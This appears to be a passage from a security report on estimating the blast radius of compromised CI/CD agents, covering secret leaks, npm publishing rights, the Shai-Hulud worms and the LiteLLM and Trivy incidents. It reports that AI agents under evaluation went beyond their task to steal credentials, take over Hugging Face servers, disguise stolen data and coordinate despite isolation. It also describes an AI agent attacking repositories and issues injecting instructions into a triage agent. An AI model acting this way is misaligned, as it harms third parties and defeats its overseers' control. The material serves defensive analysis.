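Checking who can start each workflow greatly reduced false alarms. TaintAWI found possible routes in 881 workflows, then ruled out 362 because an effective restriction kept outsiders from using them. Most of these restrictions came from the ready-made components that run the agents. Maintainers had added an effective check to the workflow itself in only 56 of the 881 workflows.

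A tool could score perfectly on this test and still miss much of the blast radius. Cline's triage workflow fits the pattern that TaintAWI looks for, but the tool would not have followed the attack's route through the cache. No scanner could tell from the workflow files alone that the nightly tokens could publish production versions. At HashiCorp, most of the malicious workflows did not exist until the attacker pushed them, so a scan of the existing files would have missed them. An analyst would have needed to find out which accounts could add a workflow and which secrets it would receive.

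### How many repositories are exposed

No 2026 study appears to have counted the public repositories that give an agent more permissions than its task requires. Counting them would be difficult because it would require judging what each task needs and finding permissions that the workflow file doesn't state.

The nearest figure comes from Wang and colleagues, who confirmed 496 flaws, equal to 3.7% of the workflows they examined. The flaws were in 440 repositories, about 4% of the 10,792 in the sample. But these figures measure exposure to outside text, not excessive permissions. They would leave out a workflow with far too much authority if only maintainers could start it, and include a narrowly limited labelling job if strangers could manipulate its labels.

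The figure also covers more than agents. About 79% of the flaws involved a GitHub component that only sends text to a model and returns the answer. In 103 cases, or 0.8% of the workflows, outside text reached the prompt of an agent that could act on its own. Many of the flaws were also copies of one another. An old version of an official GitHub template accounted for 93 of TaintAWI's 519 alerts, and the copies remained vulnerable after GitHub fixed the original.

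These percentages may already be out of date. Wang and colleagues found 5,212 workflows that used Anthropic's agent component, while *GitInject* reports a GitHub search in September 2026 that returned about 30,300 workflow files mentioning it. Part of the difference is probably growth, but Wang and colleagues also excluded forks, while the later figure is a raw search count.

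## How secrets extend the reach

An attacker can use a shared cache or a trigger to move between workflows in the same project, but a stolen secret can give them access to systems outside it, such as a cloud account, a package registry or another company's servers. That access can outlast the break-in. If a maintainer shuts down a compromised runner, attacks that depend on that machine stop, but anyone who has copied a token from it may still be able to use the token elsewhere.

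### When a secret becomes an edge

In an attack graph, a secret links the condition that an attacker holds it to the condition that the attacker can do whatever it permits on another system. The link is an AND node because other conditions must also hold. The secret must still be valid, the attacker must be able to connect to the system that accepts it, and that system must not require further proof, such as a code from the owner's phone.

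A secret's scope determines what its holder can do, so it matters even if the secret never leaves the agent. GitGuardian (2026), a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, describes a July 2026 test in which researchers at Noma Labs wrote a public issue that got an agent in GitHub's Agentic Workflows to copy a file from a private repository into a public comment. They did this without stealing a token, because the workflow already had permission to read the organisation's other repositories.

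A secret's lifetime determines how long it can extend a compromised agent's reach. A job's access token expires soon, but many other secrets work until someone revokes them. Of the secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022, 64% still worked in January 2026.

Sharing can give an attacker more places to obtain a secret and more systems to reach with it. If many workloads hold the same secret, an attacker needs to compromise only one of them, and the owner can't revoke the secret for that one without cutting off the rest. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, many of its research workloads used one credential for an internal package store. In June 2026, agents under evaluation used that credential to obtain an administrator's credential. A single account may also give access to many systems, as one at Hugging Face did.

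Some secrets can also be used to create others. A service that issues access tokens may sign them with a key, and anyone who steals the key can make valid tokens. Short token lifetimes give little protection until the owner replaces the key. On 19 July, agents in another OpenAI evaluation found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a readable cache, and they used it to regain administrator access. The same day, agents used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secret store. An analyst who had drawn a single edge for those credentials would have missed everything those secrets gave access to.

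### What one worm found on build machines

Some of the best public data on the secrets that build machines hold comes from the second campaign of the Shai-Hulud worm, which spread through poisoned npm packages in November 2025. When a developer or pipeline installed one of these packages, the malware searched the machine for secrets and uploaded them to public GitHub repositories, which it created with stolen credentials. Anyone, including security companies, could then read them.

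GitGuardian analysed 20,649 repositories that were public on 24 November. The malware had reported about 339,000 unique secrets, but many were false positives, including a large group from one of the malware's own components. After filtering these out and searching the victims' saved environment settings for more secrets, GitGuardian counted 33,185 unique secrets. It tested those it could and found that 3,760, about 11% of the total, still worked. The share was probably higher at the time of the theft, because many owners appeared to have revoked their secrets before the test.

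GitGuardian later traced the 33,185 secrets to 6,943 machines and found that 59% of the machines were CI/CD runners. The average is just under five unique secrets per machine, but it is a poor guide to how many secrets a typical runner holds, because the same secret can be on many machines.

*Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025), by Wiz, another security company, also found that most victims were not personal computers, with developers' machines making up only 23% of infections. The two results are hard to compare exactly because Wiz counts infections and the other source counts machines, and a pipeline that ran several times may have been infected several times.

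The stolen secrets varied greatly in how long they stayed valid. More than half of those that Wiz could verify were short-lived tokens, and only 25 of these still worked on 1 December. But over 60% of the leaked npm tokens were still valid around then. Entro's *Banks, Governments, Fortune 500 Tech* also found powerful cloud and pipeline credentials that still worked more than 72 hours after the campaign became public.

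None of this measures what agents can reach. As GitGuardian points out, the campaign didn't need to manipulate an agent, and the published figures don't separate machines that ran an agent from those that didn't. A coding agent with an unrestricted shell could probably find much of what the malware found, while one confined to a single folder might find nothing. The sample is also far from random, since Wiz attributes more than 60% of infections to two packages.

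At least 1,071 of the 3,760 working secrets were GitHub tokens, but these counts don't show how much access each secret gave. GitHub tokens may also be overrepresented, because the malware needed one for every upload.

GitGuardian also found 24,008 unique secrets in public configuration files for MCP, a standard for connecting agents to tools, and confirmed that 2,117 were valid. The count covers only published files, so it can't show how often people keep working credentials in these files on private machines.

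### From exposed tokens to Hugging Face's pipeline

In the July 2026 intrusion, OpenAI's agents used a series of secrets to get from the public internet to Hugging Face's build pipeline. They were being evaluated on exploiting flaws in test programs, but OpenAI found that they instead looked for ready-made solutions and guessed that Hugging Face might host some. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol.

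On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform. It posted the credentials on an improvised message board, where agents in other evaluations could pick them up. The credentials only let the agents do what ordinary users can do, such as upload a dataset.

Hugging Face's servers process what users upload. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that made one of these servers return its own settings, including production credentials. Later that day, agents began running their own code on the servers, eventually on 41 of them.

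One GPT-5.6 agent obtained temporary credentials for the machine it had reached. These let it inspect that machine, but Hugging Face's systems blocked it from reading the secrets of the wider cluster, a group of machines managed together. Other agents took full control of a machine and read cluster secrets, including a key to the company's source code and another to its private network.

The agents also exploited a connector account that several internal clusters shared, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarises Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). A setup error had put the account in a group with full administrator rights, so one stolen credential gave the agents control of several clusters. An attack graph based on the connector's intended permissions would have omitted this route.

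Hugging Face had also restricted network access to its source code, so an attacker needed both the network key and the code key. The second requirement added little protection, even though it looks like a strong AND node in a graph, because both keys were among the cluster secrets that the agents had read.

On 13 July, agents used the code key to change a private repository, open a draft pull request and start the project's pipeline. One step in the pipeline contacted an outside address. The pull request was then closed without being merged, and the change did not reach any release or production system.

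### Where the two accounts differ

Hugging Face investigated using records from its own systems, while OpenAI used records from its agents. The table compares their findings.

| | OpenAI's account | Hugging Face's account, as summarised by noze |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 11 to 13 July, for the compromise of production systems | 9 to 13 July, from the first recorded action |
| Administrator access | Equivalent to an administrator on one cluster, with high privileges on another | Administrator on several internal clusters |
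| Source code | A changed repository, a draft pull request and a pipeline run | Write access and a pull request, but no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes found |
| Data | Four private code repositories, plus some private datasets | Five datasets of test solutions, plus an internal database that the agents read but did not alter |
| Released software | No merge, release or deployment | Published packages and container images match the expected versions |

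Most of the differences come from what each company counted. Hugging Face's dates include the preparation on other companies' systems. OpenAI's summary describes administrator access more narrowly, but elsewhere its report describes administrative access "across multiple Hugging Face clusters".

The accounts of the source code are harder to reconcile. A draft pull request normally needs a branch with a change on it, so Hugging Face's finding can't fully describe what the agents did. It probably describes what remained afterwards, since OpenAI reports that the branch was deleted. The wording may also be looser in noze's summary than in the original.

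Neither company found any unauthorised software change that had shipped. Before Hugging Face knew whose agents were responsible, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that its packages and container images were clean. A match between these files and their expected versions is good evidence that nobody swapped a file after it was built, but weaker evidence against a change made before the build. Both accounts indicate that no such change was merged. However, noze points out that no independent forensic investigation had confirmed Hugging Face's findings.

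### Access and damage

The agents were mainly looking for the answers to a test, but they obtained far more access than they used. According to OpenAI, they held credentials for Hugging Face's production databases, several cloud environments and internal messaging. noze reports that they could reach 181 devices through the private network.

The agents copied private data and source code, and Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. A thief who wanted to sell the data, or a saboteur who wanted to put malicious code into a release, could have started from the same credentials. It is unclear whether a saboteur could have merged a change, because write access doesn't always include the right to merge.

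InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports on an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups. They found that roughly 700 agents being evaluated had worked out a way to communicate and coordinate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents influenced each other through their messages, which OpenAI lists among the causes of the incident, but no outsider was steering them.

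### LiteLLM's unrevoked key

LiteLLM is an open-source tool that gives developers a single interface to many language models. Its makers also ran an experimental platform for agents that wrote code and opened pull requests. In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, Jensen and Wang (2026) explain how a key to that platform led to a malicious release. Both work for LiteLLM, so this is the company's own account.

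On 27 May 2026, someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file that contained the platform's master key. The company quickly noticed, replaced the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but it never revoked the master key. Replacing the file made the key harder to find, but the key still worked. Cline's failed revocation, described in the previous section, had a similar result.

An attacker used the key on 10 October, 136 days later. The platform held a GitHub token so that its agents could open pull requests. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and nobody had narrowed its scope, so the attacker gained owner-level control of every repository. GitHub normally requires owners to reconfirm their identity before sensitive changes, but this token was exempt because it came from a login that had already passed that check.

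The attacker didn't need to trick an agent, because the platform stored the token that the agents used. An analyst who considered only what a compromised agent could be persuaded to do would have missed this route. The token's blast radius would have been much the same whether the attacker got it from the platform or by tricking an agent.

Late on 10 October, the attacker obtained further secrets within the pipeline by pushing workflows to temporary branches and collecting the tokens of two engineers with maintainer privileges, then deleted the records of the runs within minutes (The Hacker News, *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens and Hijack Release*, 2026). Zanki (2026) reported these runs in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, after the malicious release on 21 October. If LiteLLM had noticed the runs the day they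 happened, it would have had 11 days to replace the tokens before the release.

The attacker first tried to change the release repository through an ordinary proposal. When they couldn't get the required approval, they used the owner's token to switch off the restriction. Publishing also required two people. One approval normally had to come from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but that week the company had relaxed this rule to let any two engineers release a version. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

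Jensen and Wang note that the owner's token could have removed the approval rule anyway. The graph should therefore include two routes to the release, one through a pair of engineers' tokens and one through the owner's token alone. Restoring the physical device would close the first route but leave the second open.

The malicious version of LiteLLM stole credentials from the machines that installed it. In *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, Martin (2026) reports Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. A download does not necessarily mean a victim, and no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin wrote, five days after the release. But the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload.

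### How time enters an estimate

The graphs described so far show whether an attacker can use a secret, but not for how long. That depends on how quickly someone detects the theft and then revokes the secret. The incidents provide a few measurements of these intervals.

| Interval | Time |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM's master key, from exposure to the attacker's first known use | 136 days |
| LiteLLM's owner token, from theft to the malicious release | 11 days |
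| Hugging Face, from the first code on a server to administrative access on several clusters | Under 13 hours |
| LiteLLM's users, from the malicious release to the first known tests of stolen cloud credentials | About 4.5 hours |
| LiteLLM's malicious release, from publication to quarantine on the Python package registry | About 1 hour 43 minutes |

The risk from a secret that is exposed but not known to be stolen depends mainly on how long it remains valid. Suppose, for illustration, that an exposed key has a 5% chance each month of falling into an attacker's hands. If the owner revokes it after one month, the chance that an attacker obtained it first is 5%. After five months, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. This assumes the same risk every month, which is probably wrong for a key in a public repository, where the danger may be greatest in the first hours.

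Once an attacker has a secret, the estimate depends on whether they can use it before the project revokes it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attacker who steals a certain token reaches a release workflow in less than six hours in half of all cases, and in less than a day in 90%. The edge to the release workflow then has a probability of 0.5 if the project always revokes the token after six hours, and 0.9 if it always takes a day. A handful of incidents is too few to provide reliable figures for this calculation.

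The Hugging Face timeline shows why the analyst should treat detection and revocation separately. By OpenAI's record, the first agent command ran on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on 11 July. Agents found the source-code key at 19:32 and the network key at 20:18. noze puts their use of the shared connector at 22:43. If Hugging Face had shut down every affected server at 22:07, six hours after the first command, it might have prevented the use of the connector. But the agents would still have had the source-code and network keys, which they used the next day from a machine outside Hugging Face. Hugging Face would also have had to revoke those keys to prevent that.

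The registry quarantined the malicious version of LiteLLM before the first known tests of credentials stolen from its users. The quarantine prevented new infections, but it couldn't invalidate secrets that the malware had already sent out.

Detection time should also include the time until someone acts, because an early alert may change nothing. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its agents' activity on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. At Hugging Face, several security tools produced signals during the intrusion, which took place partly over a weekend, but nobody connected them in time. A team that assumes a one-hour response because its tools send alerts within an hour may underestimate the blast radius.

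Finally, a defender may not know which secrets to revoke. The agents had disguised much of the data they sent out of Hugging Face. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after decoding the traffic. Revoking only that quarter would have left most of the stolen secrets valid. LiteLLM revoked every token for every internal system and outside service, including those it had no reason to think the attacker had reached. An attack graph can help by listing the secrets the compromised component can reach, if the graph includes the permissions those secrets actually carry.

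## Publishing rights and the spread to users

An attacker who steals the right to publish a package can send code to everyone who installs it, including people who have never heard of the project or its agent, whereas a stolen cloud key gives access to one company's systems. Most published measurements of this spread cover npm, which GitHub owns.

### Who may publish a package

On npm, the user account that first publishes a package becomes its maintainer and can add others, as Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues explain in *Small World with High Risks* (2019). The maintainers may not be the people who control the source repository. An analyst therefore has to check both who can publish the package and who can change the repository, because rules that protect the repository don't stop someone who can upload straight to the registry.

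An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account gets all of that person's publishing rights. As a partial defence, npm now makes high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code, according to InfoQ (2026).

A maintainer who publishes by hand can confirm the release with two-factor authentication (2FA), a second proof of identity such as a code from a device. A pipeline can't provide that proof, so maintainers have usually given it a personal access token that skips 2FA. According to npm's documentation, such a token never has more permissions than its owner. The owner can limit it to up to 50 packages or scopes (groups of packages with a shared prefix), or let it cover every package the account can access. Leatherman, who maintains the 11ty packages, gives each repository a token for a single package, so a leaked token exposes only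 that package.

A token with organisation access can manage the organisation's settings, teams and members, but it needs separate permission to publish packages. Until the end of July 2026, an attacker with any leaked token that skipped 2FA could reach well beyond the packages listed for that token. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) explains that the attacker could use it to create new tokens, add a maintainer or change which workflows may publish. These actions now require a person to pass a 2FA check. The tokens can still publish directly, although npm plans to end that in January 2027.

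Trusted publishing needs no stored token, because npm accepts a short-lived identity from a workflow that the package's owner has specified by GitHub account, repository and workflow file. npm then returns a credential that expires within minutes. A package can have up to ten such configurations. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), matching any one is enough, so adding a strict configuration does not limit what a looser one allows.

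Tokens and trusted publishers can both be limited to staging, or uploading a version that a maintainer must approve. Since 3 September 2026, new trusted-publishing configurations can only stage unless the owner also allows direct publishing. Older configurations kept their permissions.

The table shows what a compromised agent could release if it controlled the workflow that holds each right.

| Right held by the workflow | What the agent could release without a person's approval |
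|---|---|
| Token for all packages, skipping 2FA | Every package the token's owner can publish |
| Token for selected packages, skipping 2FA | The selected packages and scopes |
| Token with organisation access only | Nothing |
| Stage-only token | No new versions |
| Trusted publishing, direct | Every package that names this workflow |
| Trusted publishing, staging only | No new versions |

A compromised agent may still affect users even if it can't publish new versions of a package. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) warns that stage-only tokens can still move distribution tags, the labels that decide which version people get by default. An agent with such a token might direct users back to an old version with a known flaw.

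The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, rates publishing from a maintainer's own machine with strong two-factor authentication as the most secure option for many projects, partly because it has a smaller blast radius than publishing from a pipeline. It recommends this mainly for security-critical libraries with a few trusted maintainers, since manual releases slow larger teams down. An agent on the maintainer's laptop could still alter the code before the maintainer approves the upload.

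### From a package to its dependents

The analyst next finds out which other software uses the packages an agent can release. In a dependency graph, each package is a node, with an edge to every package it uses directly. Zimmermann and colleagues define a package's reach as all packages that depend on it, directly or through others. A maintainer's reach combines the reaches of all packages they can publish, counting each dependent only once. The same calculation works for a compromised agent if the analyst starts from every package its pipeline can release and includes those packages in the total.

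Zimmermann and colleagues applied these measures to 676,539 npm packages, using data up to April 2018. Installing an average package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. Highly popular packages often reached more than 100,000 others. The researchers estimated that vetting about 140 of the more than 150,000 maintainers would halve the risk from compromised accounts.

Average reach does not show this concentration, but an attacker would look for the package with the greatest reach. In one of the paper's examples, two groups of six packages have the same average reach, 0.83. One group has a package that reaches all five others, while no package in the other group reaches more than three.

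*Decoding Dependency Risks* (2025), a more recent study of Java packages, reports that 62.89% of the latest releases in the Maven registry inherit known vulnerabilities through up to three levels of indirect dependencies. This isn't the share a malicious release would reach, because a new release spreads to projects that update, while old vulnerabilities persist in projects that don't.

*Pinning Is Futile* (2025) comes closer to measuring the spread of a malicious release on npm. It counts only dependents that would accept a new version automatically, and weights them by downloads:

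impact of package A = downloads of the dependents a new version of A would reach ÷ downloads of all packages

Suppose packages B and C use A directly, D and E use B, and F uses C. The reach of A is five packages. But C is pinned to an older version of A, so it accepts only that exact version, and a malicious release of A reaches only B, D and E. If these three together have 10,000 monthly downloads and the whole registry has 1,000,000, the impact is 1%. If C and F have another 90,000, ignoring the pin would raise the estimate to 10%.

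Even if D pins its version of B, it can still receive the malicious A, because B accepts new versions of A. An application can protect itself with a lock file, which fixes the versions of all its direct and indirect dependencies until a developer regenerates it. *Pinning Is Futile* suggests that npm let package maintainers publish their lock files too, which would protect the packages that depend on theirs. However, Zimmermann and colleagues note that a lock file also holds back security fixes.

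### From downloads to harmed users

A dependency graph shows who could receive a malicious version, but not how many people will install it before the registry removes it. A simple estimate is the package's downloads per hour, times the hours the version stays available, times the share of downloads that fetch the newest version. If a package has 500 downloads an hour, the registry removes the malicious version after three hours, and 40% of downloads fetch the newest version, the estimate is 500 × 3 × 0.4 = 600 malicious downloads.

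Time to removal alone is a poor guide to how widely a malicious release spreads. LiteLLM's was downloaded an estimated 49,000 times even though the registry quarantined it in under two hours, while Cline's was downloaded about 4,000 times in eight hours.

Even an exact download count doesn't show how many machines installed the package. One pipeline may download the same version on every run, while one download to a company's internal mirror may supply hundreds of machines. Installing a package doesn't always run the malicious code either. Many attacks use install scripts, which npm used to run automatically. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that npm would run a dependency's install scripts only if the project allows them. Even when install scripts are blocked, malicious code can run when an application loads the package.

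Suppose the package above has 2,000 dependents. Of the 600 malicious downloads, 400 come from 20 pipelines that fetch it repeatedly and 200 come from separate machines, so 220 systems are affected. If the code runs on half of them and finds a working secret on a fifth of those, it steals secrets from 22 systems. A news report could give the size of this incident as anything from 22 to 2,000, depending on what it counts.

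One installation can also matter more than thousands of others. In 2026, a workflow that signs OpenAI's Mac applications downloaded a malicious version of Axios, a widely used JavaScript library. According to Adventures in Nodeland, a developer's blog, OpenAI had to replace the signing certificates for ChatGPT Desktop, Codex and Atlas. Users of all three had to update because older versions were due to stop working after 8 May.

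Agents also install packages themselves. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports estimates from Bloom Security, based on data from dozens of organisations, that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical user's machine and nearly 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, adds that the average machine runs three agents. Bloom sells protection against such installations, and its figures don't show how many of the packages people would have installed anyway. Still, they suggest that a blast-radius estimate based only on what developers install by hand would miss many installations.

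### How the Shai-Hulud worms spread

The downstream user may be another project's pipeline, with publishing rights of its own. The Shai-Hulud worms exploit this. If they find an npm publishing token on a machine, they can release infected versions of the packages it covers, and the people who install those become the next victims.

Package reach underestimates how far a worm can spread. Suppose a developer uses an infected package in a private application and also maintains a popular library that doesn't depend on it. The dependency graph has no edge from the infected package to the library, but the worm can still move between them by stealing the developer's token. To include this route, an analyst would need to know which machines install a package and which publishing rights those machines hold, but public registry data doesn't contain that information.

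The first worm, in 2025, compromised 195 packages and pushed more than 500 malicious versions, according to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks*. Both figures describe the same attack, so comparing one wave's package count with another's version count will be misleading.

In the 2026 attack known as Mini Shai-Hulud, attackers used one stolen token to publish 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in 22 minutes, according to Akeyless' *npm Just Killed the Skeleton Key*. Akeyless has an interest in the story because it sells tools for managing secrets. Still, its figures show that defenders may have very little time, since revoking the token an hour after the theft would have been too late. VPN Central's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack*, citing the security firm Socket, reports that on 19 May npm cancelled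 every token that could both write to packages and skip 2FA. npm also urged maintainers to move to trusted publishing.

Less than two weeks later, attackers published malicious packages through trusted publishing itself. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that an attack on 1 June compromised at least 32 Red Hat packages with a combined average of about 80,000 weekly downloads. The malicious versions were new, so that average presumably reflects the packages' normal traffic, not the number of infected downloads.

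The attacks continued into August, when *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a wave spread from one compromised GitHub account to hundreds of packages. *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that GitGuardian found a variant that month that searched 469 locations for credentials, up from 189 in earlier versions. The new list included the configuration files of AI tools. A longer list gives the worm more chances to find a publishing token, but it doesn't show how often the worm succeeds.

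### A genuine workflow, a malicious release

The Red Hat attackers began with an employee's GitHub account, which could write to several repositories. They pushed a false release workflow to temporary branches, where nobody had to review it. The workflow obtained a short-lived identity from GitHub, and npm accepted it as a trusted publisher, so the attackers didn't need a stored npm token.

Every check in this process passed. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) explains that npm trusted a workflow file by its name and accepted it from any branch. The protection on the main branch held but, as in the HashiCorp attack, did not stop the attacker. The packages had valid provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built. The record correctly named the temporary branches, but nobody checked it.

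If a compromised coding agent's account can push and start workflows, its blast radius includes every package that trusts a matching workflow in that repository, even if the agent never sees a publishing token.

Other attackers have used similar methods. Boris Cipot, a security engineer at Black Duck, told SC Media that attackers had shifted from stealing fixed credentials to running code inside pipelines and taking their short-lived tokens. In *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, Mascellino (2026) reports another compromised package with valid provenance, which the security firm CloudSEK linked to a campaign in September. Provenance can help investigators trace a malicious release, but it doesn't prove that a package is safe.

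### The flaw in trusted publishing

At Red Hat, the attackers controlled an account with access to the real repositories. In October 2026, Bloom Security disclosed a flaw that could have let an outsider publish without that access. GitHub gives every repository a number that stays the same if the repository's name or owner changes, and includes that number in the identity it issues to workflows. But when an owner set up trusted publishing, npm recorded the repository's name but not its number.

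If a maintainer later renamed, moved or deleted the repository, the old name could become available. Anyone who claimed it and added a workflow with the expected filename could then publish the package. Bloom tested the whole attack on packages and repositories it controlled. GitHub retires some popular repository names, but Bloom told Zorz that it had counted only names an attacker could claim.

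The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) explains that the flaw affected only configurations whose repository had never published a version to npm. After the first successful release, npm did check the permanent number, so the typical weak point was a configuration that someone had set up and never used.

Bloom found more than 1,500 packages exposed in this way, with over 10 million downloads in total and more than a million a month. That is an average of roughly 700 monthly downloads per package, far below the traffic of the most popular packages. None of these figures is a count of victims, and Bloom doesn't know whether anyone exploited the flaw. It reported blocking a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages, but that package wasn't necessarily malicious.

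Bloom reported the problem on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. GitHub announced its fix on 2 October. A new configuration now expires unless the workflow publishes successfully within two days, and the first release ties the configuration to the repository's permanent identity. Existing configurations that had never published also expired. Zorz notes that it is unclear from GitHub's statement whether GitHub also tied older, active configurations to permanent identities. If The Hacker News' account is right, npm had already tied each of these to a permanent identity when it first published.

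The flaw doesn't make stored tokens the better choice. An attacker can copy a stored token and use it from anywhere until someone revokes it, as happened with LiteLLM's. A trusted publisher's credential lasts only minutes, but the permission to obtain one had no expiry date, so an unused configuration could stay open for months, much like a forgotten token. An attack graph therefore needs separate nodes for the credential and the permission, with edges to the permission from everything that can satisfy its conditions, such as control of the repository's name or the ability to push a matching workflow.

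For CircleCI, another pipeline service, npm asks the owner for the organisation's and project's permanent identifiers instead of their names, so the flaw was not inherent in using short-lived identities.

GitHub's second change, which affects agents more directly, makes npm reject trusted-publishing requests from workflows that start when someone comments on an issue. npm already rejected requests from workflows started by the pull-request trigger that gives outsiders' proposals access to secrets. An agent that answers issue comments therefore can't publish through its own workflow's identity, even if a maintainer has mistakenly named that workflow as a trusted publisher. It could still reach users by poisoning a cache that the real release workflow restores. Neither change would have stopped the Red Hat attack, in which a push to the genuine repository supplied the workflow that npm expected.

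## Pipeline designs that limit the damage

Each of GitHub's changes to trusted publishing closed one route to the registry and left others open, and most defences inside a pipeline work the same way. In an attack graph, a design that limits damage either removes an edge or adds a requirement the attacker must meet, so its value depends on which routes remain. Two attacks that began within hours of each other in February 2026 provide some of the best public evidence. In both, an outsider got into a workflow that could change the project, but one attack ended with a harmless commit and the other with malicious releases.

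### Datadog and Trivy

The account behind the first attack, hackerbot-claw, claimed to be an autonomous AI agent. In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper count 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments that it posted to nine repositories between 27 February and 2 March. In *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, Robinson (2026) warned that the campaign had compromised several well-known projects through common misconfigurations. The AI agent was the attacker here, and it usually broke into ordinary workflows, but the same limits matter after a break-in as when an agent is compromised.

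At Datadog, a monitoring company, hackerbot-claw opened a pull request to exploit the way one workflow handled file names. The first attempt failed. A second, 18 minutes later, ran the attacker's code in a job that could write to the repository because the workflow normally updated files. Two minutes later, the attacker pushed a commit to a new branch.

The commit was harmless, and Datadog's controls would have limited the damage from a malicious one. Its organisation-wide rules require a pull request for any change to a main branch and restrict who can change tags, the labels that mark released versions. Another setting stops workflows from creating or approving pull requests, so the attacker couldn't have used the job to approve a change. Hamsen and colleagues also found no critical secrets at risk.

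About two hours later, the same account opened two issues aimed at an AI triage agent in Datadog's main repository. They contained instructions to relabel every open issue and to edit the file that lists who is responsible for which code. The agent, which ran on Claude, ignored both. Datadog concluded that even a successful attack would not have given the attacker access to sensitive secrets or a way to change the code.

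Trivy, an open-source program that scans software for vulnerabilities, fared much worse. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) explains that attackers exploited a misconfigured workflow in late February and extracted a privileged token. The token belonged to aqua-bot, an account Aqua used for automation. According to StepSecurity, the attacker used the token to make the repository private, delete years of releases and publish a suspicious version of Trivy's editor extension.

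Aqua disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced credentials, but missed some. On 19 March, attackers used the aqua-bot account to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, a component that runs Trivy inside other projects' workflows. Both stole secrets from the machines that ran them. More than 10,000 workflows refer to trivy-action, according to BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (2026). Aqua says it contained the attack in about three hours, but three days later the attackers published two more malicious versions and made internal Aqua repositories public.

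BoostSecurity first suspected that Aqua had never replaced the stolen token. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* gives another possible explanation. Aqua took a few days to revoke all its credentials, so an attacker could have used a token that still worked to read the new secrets. In an attack graph, this is an edge from an old credential to its replacement. *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion* (itaysk, 2026) announced that the project had since reset every credential.

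### Why the comparison is not an experiment

The two cases differed in several ways, so Datadog's rules may not explain the whole difference in outcome. Datadog's vulnerable job had a token for one repository, while Trivy's had a token that worked across the organisation. The attacker's aims may have differed too. Hackerbot-claw left a mark at Datadog and stopped, and Hamsen and colleagues describe no attempt to change the main branch or a tag. They base their conclusion that the rules would have held on Datadog's settings and logs, not on a blocked attack.

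The attackers may not have been the same. StepSecurity attributed the theft of Trivy's token to hackerbot-claw, but a timeline from the maintainers' audit logs, reproduced by the blogger Robert, shows someone using the token about 15 hours before hackerbot-claw opened its pull request at Trivy. Another account, MegaGame10418, had opened a malicious pull request there earlier. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* quotes a Trivy maintainer who thought the two accounts likely belonged to the same attacker. ramimac (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, rejects that view, citing Aqua's later finding that hackerbot-claw behaved differently from the intruder. Hackerbot-claw may still have used the token, since aqua-bot created branches with the same unusual name that hackerbot-claw used elsewhere.

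So we can't tell from the comparison how much of the difference came from branch rules, narrower credentials or a less destructive attacker. From the two accounts, I think narrower credentials made the most difference, but the evidence for that comes from following the Trivy token through the graph.

### How one credential undid several barriers

To release a version of Trivy, someone had to put code in the repository and create a version tag, which started the release workflow. The workflow then needed a signing key and credentials for three registries. On a diagram, these look like separate requirements feeding an AND node.

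The aqua-bot token met the first two requirements directly. The release workflow met the rest once the attacker started it, because it loaded the registry credentials and the signing key for whatever code it was building. BoostSecurity found that at least 33 workflows used the token, so an attacker could have stolen it from many places. The attacker also used the token to delete the public discussion of the February break-in, which made the March attack harder to recognise.

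Suppose a release has three barriers and an attacker has a 0.1 chance of getting past each. If the barriers are independent, the chance of getting past all three is 0.1³, or 0.001. If one token opens all three and the attacker has a 0.1 chance of stealing it, the chance is 0.1, which is a hundred times higher. Adding a fourth barrier that accepts the same token would not lower that chance.

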